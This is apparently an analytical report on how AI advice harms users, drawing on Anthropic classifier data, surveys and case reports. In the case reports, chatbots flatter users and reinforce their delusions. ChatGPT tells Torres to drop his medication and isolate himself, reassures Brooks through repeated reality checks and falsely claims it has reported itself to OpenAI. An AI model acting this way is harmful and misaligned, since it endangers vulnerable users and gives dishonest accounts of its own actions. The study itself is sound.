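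Classification errors could push the rates in the other direction. In validation, more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still have been rated severe. False alarms also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the classifier wrongly found an adopted belief in one of every 5,000 conversations, 300 of the 720 cases reported in the sample, over 40%, would be false. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.048%.

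The rates are also calculated per conversation, not per person, so one person in a long crisis might account for dozens of conversations. The sample includes only Claude users, and other chatbots may attract different people and respond to them differently. The data don't show what these users would have believed or done without a chatbot.

### How users rated the harmful conversations

Anthropic also keeps conversations that users have marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in different groups, using a sample of more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

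| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for harm | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Much lower |

Users who had come to believe something false tended to approve of the conversation that persuaded them, while those who recognised a bad result disapproved. A developer that trained on these ratings would mostly learn about mistakes that users had already noticed. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, ratings differed in the same way before and after the outcome, but every participant learned the result.

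The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a product of the method, because the classifier identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The comparison also can't show that users preferred the harmful answers to better ones, because they never saw the alternatives. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Whether such ratings make a chatbot worse depends on how the developer uses them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models by having it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that could lead Claude to take over the user's judgement. The share of harmful answers among those picked changed little when there were more to choose from. In this test, the reward model did not turn users' approval into a strong preference for harmful answers, but it did not correct for that approval either. The researchers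 did not train a new chatbot on the scores, and they describe their method of judging the answers as noisy.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, especially around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. User approval may have made each new version more agreeable. Alternatively, more vulnerable users may have started giving ratings, or existing users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have led to fewer complaints about simple failures, which would increase the share of every other kind of conversation.

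### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals usually know more than chatbot developers about what happened after a prediction. But to measure the retraining loop, they would also need to know whether a doctor saw the prediction, whether it changed the treatment, and how the next version of the model performed. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had mainly used research databases to develop and test methods for updating models.

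Retraining a hospital model on outcomes it has influenced may make the next version worse, but the evidence for this comes from theory and from simulations such as those by Adam and colleagues. Vanderbilt's readmission data came from a working hospital but were ambiguous.

Measurements may be scarce partly because hospitals don't retrain many of their models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, suggests that models in use often lack a plan for updating. If nobody retrains a model, its errors can't carry over into a later version, though its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. The review also rated many of these models at high risk of bias, even though hospitals consistently described them as successful in their own assessments.

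Complaints and lawsuits may be an unreliable measure of harm, because people may be more likely to pursue them when AI is involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), as described by Cambridge Judge Business School, studied how people respond when medical care injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible and were more likely to want legal action when AI had been involved than when only a human doctor had. The difference was smaller when they learned that the doctor had worked closely with the AI.

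Choi and colleagues studied reactions, so their results don't show how often AI injures patients. The results suggest that complaints would be a poor measure of this. Patients may complain more readily when they know AI played a part than they would about the same mistake by a doctor, and they can't report AI's part if they don't know about it. The school's article gives a figure of about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year in the United States, but no figure for those involving AI.

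In an experiment by Reis and colleagues, described in the same article, people gave poorer descriptions of their symptoms when they believed they were writing to an AI instead of a doctor. Medical chat logs may therefore be incomplete. If a patient leaves out an important symptom, the chatbot's advice can look reasonable to anyone reading the log and still be wrong for that patient.

### Surveys about health advice

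Surveys can reach people whose chats and medical records researchers never see, but their estimates of how many people use AI differ widely. In a Harris Poll for Merck Manuals, *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026), 1,285 of 2,057 US adults used AI for medical information. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Two Polls Find Declining Trust In and Use of AI* puts the figure for chatbots at only about 20%. The wording may explain part of the gap, since "AI tools" can include the automatic summaries above search results.

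CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports that 76% of AI users in a Pew Research Center survey called its health information accurate. Most users have no independent way to check, so this figure is a better measure of acceptance than of accuracy. A doctor could sometimes correct a mistake, but a poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by Medical Brief, found that only 58% of adults who used AI for physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. For mental health the figure was 42%. The rest missed one chance of correction, but the poll figures don't measure harm, since some of these people may not have needed professional help.

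### The claim that one in five lost money

According to Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, 19% of 2,000 US adults surveyed by Pearl.com in 2025 said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. This figure is widely repeated, but other reports describe it differently.

InvestmentNews' *More Americans turning to AI for retirement advice, but experts urge caution* (2025) identifies Censuswide as the polling firm and also reports that 19% of the Americans surveyed had these losses. But it reports that only 20% had used AI for personal finance advice. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, and the losses came from financial advice, then about 95% of the people who asked AI about money lost more than $100, which is hard to believe.

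The headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI*, suggests, more plausibly, that the 19% refers only to people who took such advice. In that case, about 4% of all adults lost money. However, the summary under the headline again refers to 19% of Americans. A third possibility is that respondents also counted losses from advice on other subjects, since InvestmentNews refers only to "bad AI advice". The wording of the survey question could settle this, but InvestmentNews doesn't give it.

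Pearl.com also has a commercial interest in the result. *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025), its press release for an earlier survey, describes a service that combines AI answers with checks by more than 12,000 human experts. Evidence that unchecked AI advice costs people money helps sell that service. This is a reason to see the full question and method before relying on the number, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

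### Two surveys with published methods

*Data: Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice* (El Issa and Renter, 2026) reports an online survey that the Harris Poll conducted for the personal finance company NerdWallet in June 2026. Of 2,003 US adults, 496 had asked a chatbot about personal finance, and 27% of those 496 had acted on its advice. Of those who had acted on it, 39% said that the advice they followed most recently had improved their finances, 29% said it had hurt them and 32% said it had made no difference.

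Those percentages are based on only about 134 people, so each has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Chance alone could explain why more people reported a benefit than a loss.

The survey also covered what people did between getting the advice and acting on it. One in five of those who followed the advice did so immediately. Another 36% first asked the chatbot more questions, 29% did more research online and 9% spoke to a financial adviser. Asking the same chatbot more questions is a weak check if it tends to agree with the user or repeat its earlier answers.

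Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults, which the polling firm Opinium carried out online for the price-comparison service in July 2026. Opinium asked the 837 who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% were not sure. Among those who said yes, 30% reported embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship.

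The "five million" in the title is extrapolated from about 190 survey respondents, including those whose only problem was embarrassment. The figure for financial losses is based on about 48 respondents. Converting the figures to shares of all adults makes the surveys easier to compare.

| Survey | Harm reported | Approximate share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl.com, if the 19% refers to all adults | Lost more than $100 | 19% |
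| Pearl.com, if it refers to users of AI financial advice | Lost more than $100 | 4% |
| El Issa and Renter | Most recent advice followed hurt their finances | 2% |
| Uswitch | Wrong advice ever caused a financial loss | 2.4% |

The surveys took place in different years and two countries and asked different questions, so close agreement would be partly luck. Still, the results of the two surveys with clearer methods are much closer to the lower interpretation of Pearl.com's figure. The published reports are not strong enough evidence for a loss rate of 19% among all adults.

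### What users cannot report

None of these surveys compares people who followed AI advice with similar people who did not. Bad financial advice is also common outside AI. In CFP Board's *Bad Online Advice Leads Majority of Americans to Make Regrettable Financial Decisions* (2025), 57% said misleading online information had led them to make a financial decision they regretted. The organisation certifies financial planners, so it also benefits from distrust of free advice. Its question covers far more than chatbots, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it shows that some AI users might have lost money without AI.

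Surveys can also miss harm that people don't recognise. Anna would tell a pollster that the chatbot had helped with her cough, and the investor whose share lagged behind the market would probably say that his finances had improved. Another investor might blame a chatbot for a loss on a sensible investment. The surveys rely on what people remember, but researchers with account records and the date and content of the advice could compare each result with the market.

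WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a study co-authored by Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management, in which 1,000 adults wrote requests for financial advice to an AI model. The researchers then simulated how people's savings would develop over a lifetime if they followed the advice and if they didn't. Following it led to higher savings overall, but the advice was less reliable in complicated situations such as losing a job.

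The study is unpublished, according to WNYC, and its result depends on what the researchers assumed people would do without AI. The researchers also assumed in their simulation that people would follow the advice, but real users may follow only the parts they like. Someone who wants to bet on a popular share might accept the suggestion to invest more and ignore the warning to diversify.

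## Case reports of patient harm and financial loss

Surveys can count the people who report a loss after following a chatbot's advice, but they rarely show how the loss happened. A case report can trace the steps from the advice to the harm for one person. In the cases below, a step is *documented* if a record supports it, such as a chat transcript, a laboratory result or a court filing. It is *alleged* if the only evidence is a later account from someone involved, which does not imply that the person is dishonest. It is *unknown* if there is neither a record nor an account.

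### A man who replaced table salt with bromide

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper limit. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

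As he improved, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The doctors had no access to the man's conversation, so the chatbot's answer to him is alleged. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, they also got a reply that included bromide. The reply included a caveat that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account credible but does not show what he typed or read.

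Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer he saw probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct, and the error arose when he applied it to food. His belief about chloride would then have led him to misuse a harmless answer in a dangerous way, rather than only making him receptive to bad advice.

He had noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia, thirst and slight unsteadiness, all of which fit bromide poisoning. It is not known whether he told ChatGPT about them. Bromide can also impair the judgement needed to interpret such signs, and by the time he reached the hospital he was blaming his neighbour. The first blood test was misleading too, because it measured bromide as chloride, so his chloride level appeared too high although he had given up chloride.

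The man who developed bromism after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT might have poisoned himself without a chatbot. Doctors have seen other recent cases caused by dietary supplements and sedatives that contain bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues argue that a medical expert would almost certainly not have suggested bromide, but the man was experimenting on himself, and his alternative to ChatGPT may have been a search engine rather than an expert. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

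### Eugene Torres and the simulated world

Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions before asking it in May 2025 about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He was fragile after a break-up and already felt that something was wrong with the world. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), ChatGPT's replies became longer and more rapturous, and he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

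Torres asked how to get out and listed the drugs he was taking. ChatGPT told him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and have as little contact with people as possible. The answers are documented in a transcript of more than 2,000 pages that Torres gave the newspaper. The evidence that he followed them seems to be his own account.

Ketamine is a dissociative anaesthetic that can make a person's surroundings feel unreal. Someone who takes more of it to escape a world they believe is false might see that feeling as proof that they are right. The New York Times does not establish that this happened to Torres, but if it did, the drug's effect would have seemed to confirm the advice. By avoiding friends and family, he also lost contact with the people most likely to object.

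About five days in, he wrote to ChatGPT that a message telling him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. The message might have stopped him, but ChatGPT replied that it was a desperate move by "the Pattern", which was part of the same fantasy.

In the second event, Torres was short of the $20 he needed to renew his ChatGPT subscription. The chatbot suggested a speech he could give a colleague and then suggested pawning his smartwatch, but neither worked. Such a quick and clear failure ought to correct an error, and it did make him suspicious, but he took his suspicion to the same chatbot. ChatGPT now agreed that it had manipulated him, claimed to have done the same to 12 other people, and urged him to expose it. He believed this too. When the article appeared in June 2025, he thought he was talking to a sentient AI whose morality he had to protect from OpenAI.

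In Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model, the user and the chatbot discuss only one question. Torres, however, went from asking whether the world was a simulation to asking whether ChatGPT had deceived him, and ChatGPT agreed with his new opinion as readily as with the old one. The failed plans discredited some of ChatGPT's answers, but he still relied on it to explain why the plans had failed.

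Gruber (2025), who writes a technology blog, objects that the article offers plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. This is a fair criticism of any claim about what caused the delusions, but it has less force against the drug advice, since Torres asked a specific question, got a specific instruction and reportedly followed it.

### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

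Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario who had not finished high school, had always felt capable of more than he had achieved. On 6 May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about the number pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) quotes the conversation at length. After 36 messages, ChatGPT was comparing his remarks to the ideas of advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. Over the following days, it told him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics and that it could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On 15 May, at the chatbot's urging, he sent warnings to security agencies in Canada and the United States.

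Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, according to The New York Times (2025), and it reassured him every time. He also looked for outside opinions. Four old friends were enthusiastic, which encouraged him. His brother told him to snap out of it. When Brooks told ChatGPT this, it offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

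Hardly any of the experts Brooks contacted replied. One unanswered message is weak evidence against a discovery, because busy people ignore most strangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of experts would ignore such a message if the discovery were real and 99% would if it were not. One unanswered message would then multiply the odds against the discovery by only 1.1, but thirty would multiply them by about 17 if each expert decided independently. ChatGPT instead told Brooks that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains before he went out.

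Later the chatbot claimed to have decoded a signal from space, and Brooks wrote to dozens of junior researchers. None replied, which troubled him more because he had expected at least one of them to be interested in aliens.

On 24 May he consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, for the second time. About a week earlier, it had told him that his theory, if viable, would make him a genius almost without precedent. That reply was conditional, but it did not clearly warn him that the theory was wrong. This time he realised that his first questions had been leading, and asked how likely it was that such a discovery was mistaken. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, and then stopped believing in the discovery.

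The change of wording probably helped, but Gemini also hadn't taken part in the weeks of conversation that ChatGPT was continuing. Mehta and colleagues' chat logs suggest that a chatbot can sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier replies. Milton adds that ChatGPT had recently gained the ability to draw on a user's earlier chats, though nobody has measured how much this contributed to Brooks's case.

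When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it apologised and falsely claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs, knew that ChatGPT could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed it. ChatGPT also told Brooks that the conversation had become a feedback loop, but that explanation is no more reliable than its earlier claims about his mathematics.

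Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages and found unwavering agreement with Brooks in 86% of the chatbot's messages and praise for his uniqueness in 91%. These figures come from a single conversation, which Adler chose because it had gone wrong.

The spiral took about 300 hours over 21 days, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards, was in therapy, and had no earlier history of mental illness. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, alleging financial, reputational and emotional harm. OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn its most sycophantic update to GPT-4o before Brooks first asked about pi, so that version can't explain his experience.

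Michigan Public describes another user, James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised what had happened to him.

### A project that cost more than $25,000

Joe Alary, another Ontario man in Milton's article, lost more money. He wanted to build an AI assistant, therapist and friend, which he called AImee. It convinced him that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. Over five months he spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment and lost 60 pounds in weight.

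Alary's therapist thought he sounded manic and called the police, and he ended up in a psychiatric ward. Doctors prescribed mood stabilisers, which might have interrupted the feedback loop, but AImee validated his doubts about the drugs, and this led him to refuse them.

This finally ended when Alary hired programmers in the United States and sent them his work. They found only meaningless fragments of code, because he had been overwriting each day's work with the next day's. From the first week, he could have looked at the files, which is a far better test than asking the AI whether the project is going well.

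Milton quotes no chat logs in Alary's case, so all five steps are alleged. Alary spent $25,000, but he may have lost less if the equipment kept some resale value. He was paying for his own project, not an investment that a chatbot recommended, but the purchases belong here because the answers he got made the project seem worth the money.

### A trader who pushed his agent towards risk

In investing, the user's bias can enter before the AI makes a mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes retail traders who use AI agents, programs that can place trades by themselves. One of them, Jake Nesler, a 29-year-old software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's model Claude how he thought about risk, then gave it $100,000 in a simulated account.

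The agent kept choosing large, established companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades. Winder and colleagues' simulated investor, by contrast, got more concentrated portfolios simply by welcoming risk.

After these changes, the account gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At one point, however, it had fallen by as much as 22%, a loss that takes a 28% gain to recover. Thirty days is also far too short to tell a good strategy from a lucky one, especially when the strategy takes large risks.

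Nesler lost real money on a smaller scale. He gave the agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. The agent did badly on sport. It won about 60% of its trades on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost all the money.

An agent that is right 60% of the time can easily lose money. If each contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 when the prediction is right, the agent gets back an average of 60 cents per contract and loses 10 cents. The Los Angeles Times does not give the prices Nesler's agent paid, so this may not be why it lost money. But a trader who counted only correct predictions would have thought the agent was doing well.

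Nesler did not make that mistake. He said anybody could make money on options through "dumb luck", and he does not recommend giving the agent real cash. His case shows a user pulling a system towards his own preference, but not an error cascade. However, he published his code, so other people can now start with an agent he has already tuned to take risks, and they may not share his caution about the results.

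The article also describes a possible feedback loop across a whole market. Prediction market prices are useful partly because knowledgeable people bet on what they know. If many agents bet on what they find online, prices will increasingly reflect information that is already public. Other agents could then treat those prices as new evidence. This is only a concern so far, because nobody has established what effect the agents are having.

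### False citations in court orders

Court cases show unusually clearly how an AI error can enter an official record. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and she did not check the citations. In September 2025 the trial court denied the request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. At least nine of the order's citations referred to nonexistent cases or misrepresented real ones.

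In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), the Georgia Supreme Court reports that Leslie's appeal brief contained more bad citations, nine of which she later withdrew. The justices questioned her about the order at a hearing in March 2026. In May they cancelled the order, suspended her from practising before their court for six months and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers.

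Leslie admitted in a sworn statement that she had used AI and had not verified the citations, so the AI's answer, her action and the outcome are well documented. It is unknown what she asked the software or whether she already believed that such cases existed. As a prosecutor, she had a reason to welcome citations that supported her side, but nothing in the opinion shows that this is why she failed to check them.

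In an earlier Georgia case, an error grew after someone pointed it out. A trial judge had refused to reopen a divorce, relying on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both earlier, and the order appeared to be her work. When the wife objected on appeal, Lynch replied with 15 citations, of which 11 were fictitious or irrelevant. She used one of the fictitious cases to support a request that the wife pay Lynch's fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court cancelled the order and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the order.

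*Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports a June 2026 ruling about another Georgia order that a party's lawyer had drafted.

Court staff can also introduce these errors. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for federal judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research, and the judge issued an opinion with invented quotations. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an opinion that referred to parties and allegations unrelated to the case. Both judges admitted this in letters described in Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI*.

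Neals withdrew his opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer listed its errors. By then, lawyers had cited it as authority in another lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. A lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still trust a federal judge, so an invented quotation becomes more persuasive once it appears in an opinion. A developer who trains a legal model on court opinions would have the same reason to trust the quotation. It is unknown whether any of these orders has entered a model's training data.

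In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, a safeguard that Torres and Brooks lacked. Even so, the false citations in Payne's case came to light only after six months and an appeal.

### How people come to be cases

The cases that reach doctors, journalists and courts are unrepresentative. Torres contacted The New York Times because ChatGPT told him to alert the media, and its reporters had received quite a few similar messages. Brooks had kept his logs and wanted publicity. The man who ate bromide became ill enough to need a hospital. Someone who felt slightly unwell after a week and went back to ordinary salt would not have become a case. Even a large number of such reports cannot establish how often AI advice causes harm, because they leave out people who followed advice safely and people who never learned that it had hurt them.

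A case report also can't show what would have happened without the AI. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose psychosis first appeared during chatbot use, but note that it is unclear how many reported cases are new illness and how many are existing illness made worse. Alexander Taylor, whose death The New York Times reported in its article on Torres, had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before he fell in love with a character in his conversations and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. Police shot and killed him when he charged at them with a knife. The timing suggests that the conversations contributed, but his illness could have returned without them.

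A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Brooks kept asking whether he was deluded, so suspicion does not always protect a user. The loop can also continue after a prompt and obvious failure, as it did for Torres, who saw the chatbot's plans fail within days.

The table marks the evidence for each step.

| Case | What the AI system answered | What the user already believed or wanted | What the user did | What followed | Whether it returned |
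|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide patient | Alleged: bromide can replace chloride | Alleged: chloride in salt is harmful | Documented: took in bromide. Alleged: for three months, after asking ChatGPT | Documented: poisoning and psychosis | Unknown |
| Torres | Documented: take more ketamine and avoid people | Documented: something is wrong with the world | Alleged: did both | Alleged: a week of delusions, then failed plans to raise $20 | Documented: he challenged ChatGPT and got a new false story |
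| Brooks | Documented: his mathematics was a breakthrough | Alleged: he was capable of more | Documented: sent warnings and messages to experts | Alleged: almost no replies, then severe distress | Documented: through the conversation, until Gemini contradicted ChatGPT |
| Alary | Alleged: he was close to a theory of physics | Alleged: he could build a caring AI | Alleged: spent over $25,000 | Alleged: worthless files and a stay in a psychiatric ward | Alleged: AImee supported his doubts about medication |
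| Nesler | Alleged: cautious trades at first | Alleged: wanted more risk | Alleged: overrode the agent | Alleged: a simulated gain and about $30 of real losses | Alleged: his overrides changed later trades. Unknown: whether the results did |
| Payne's court order | Documented: false citations | Unknown | Documented: Leslie filed them unchecked | Documented: the court issued the order, and a higher court cancelled it | Documented: entered the court record. Unknown: whether any model trained on it |
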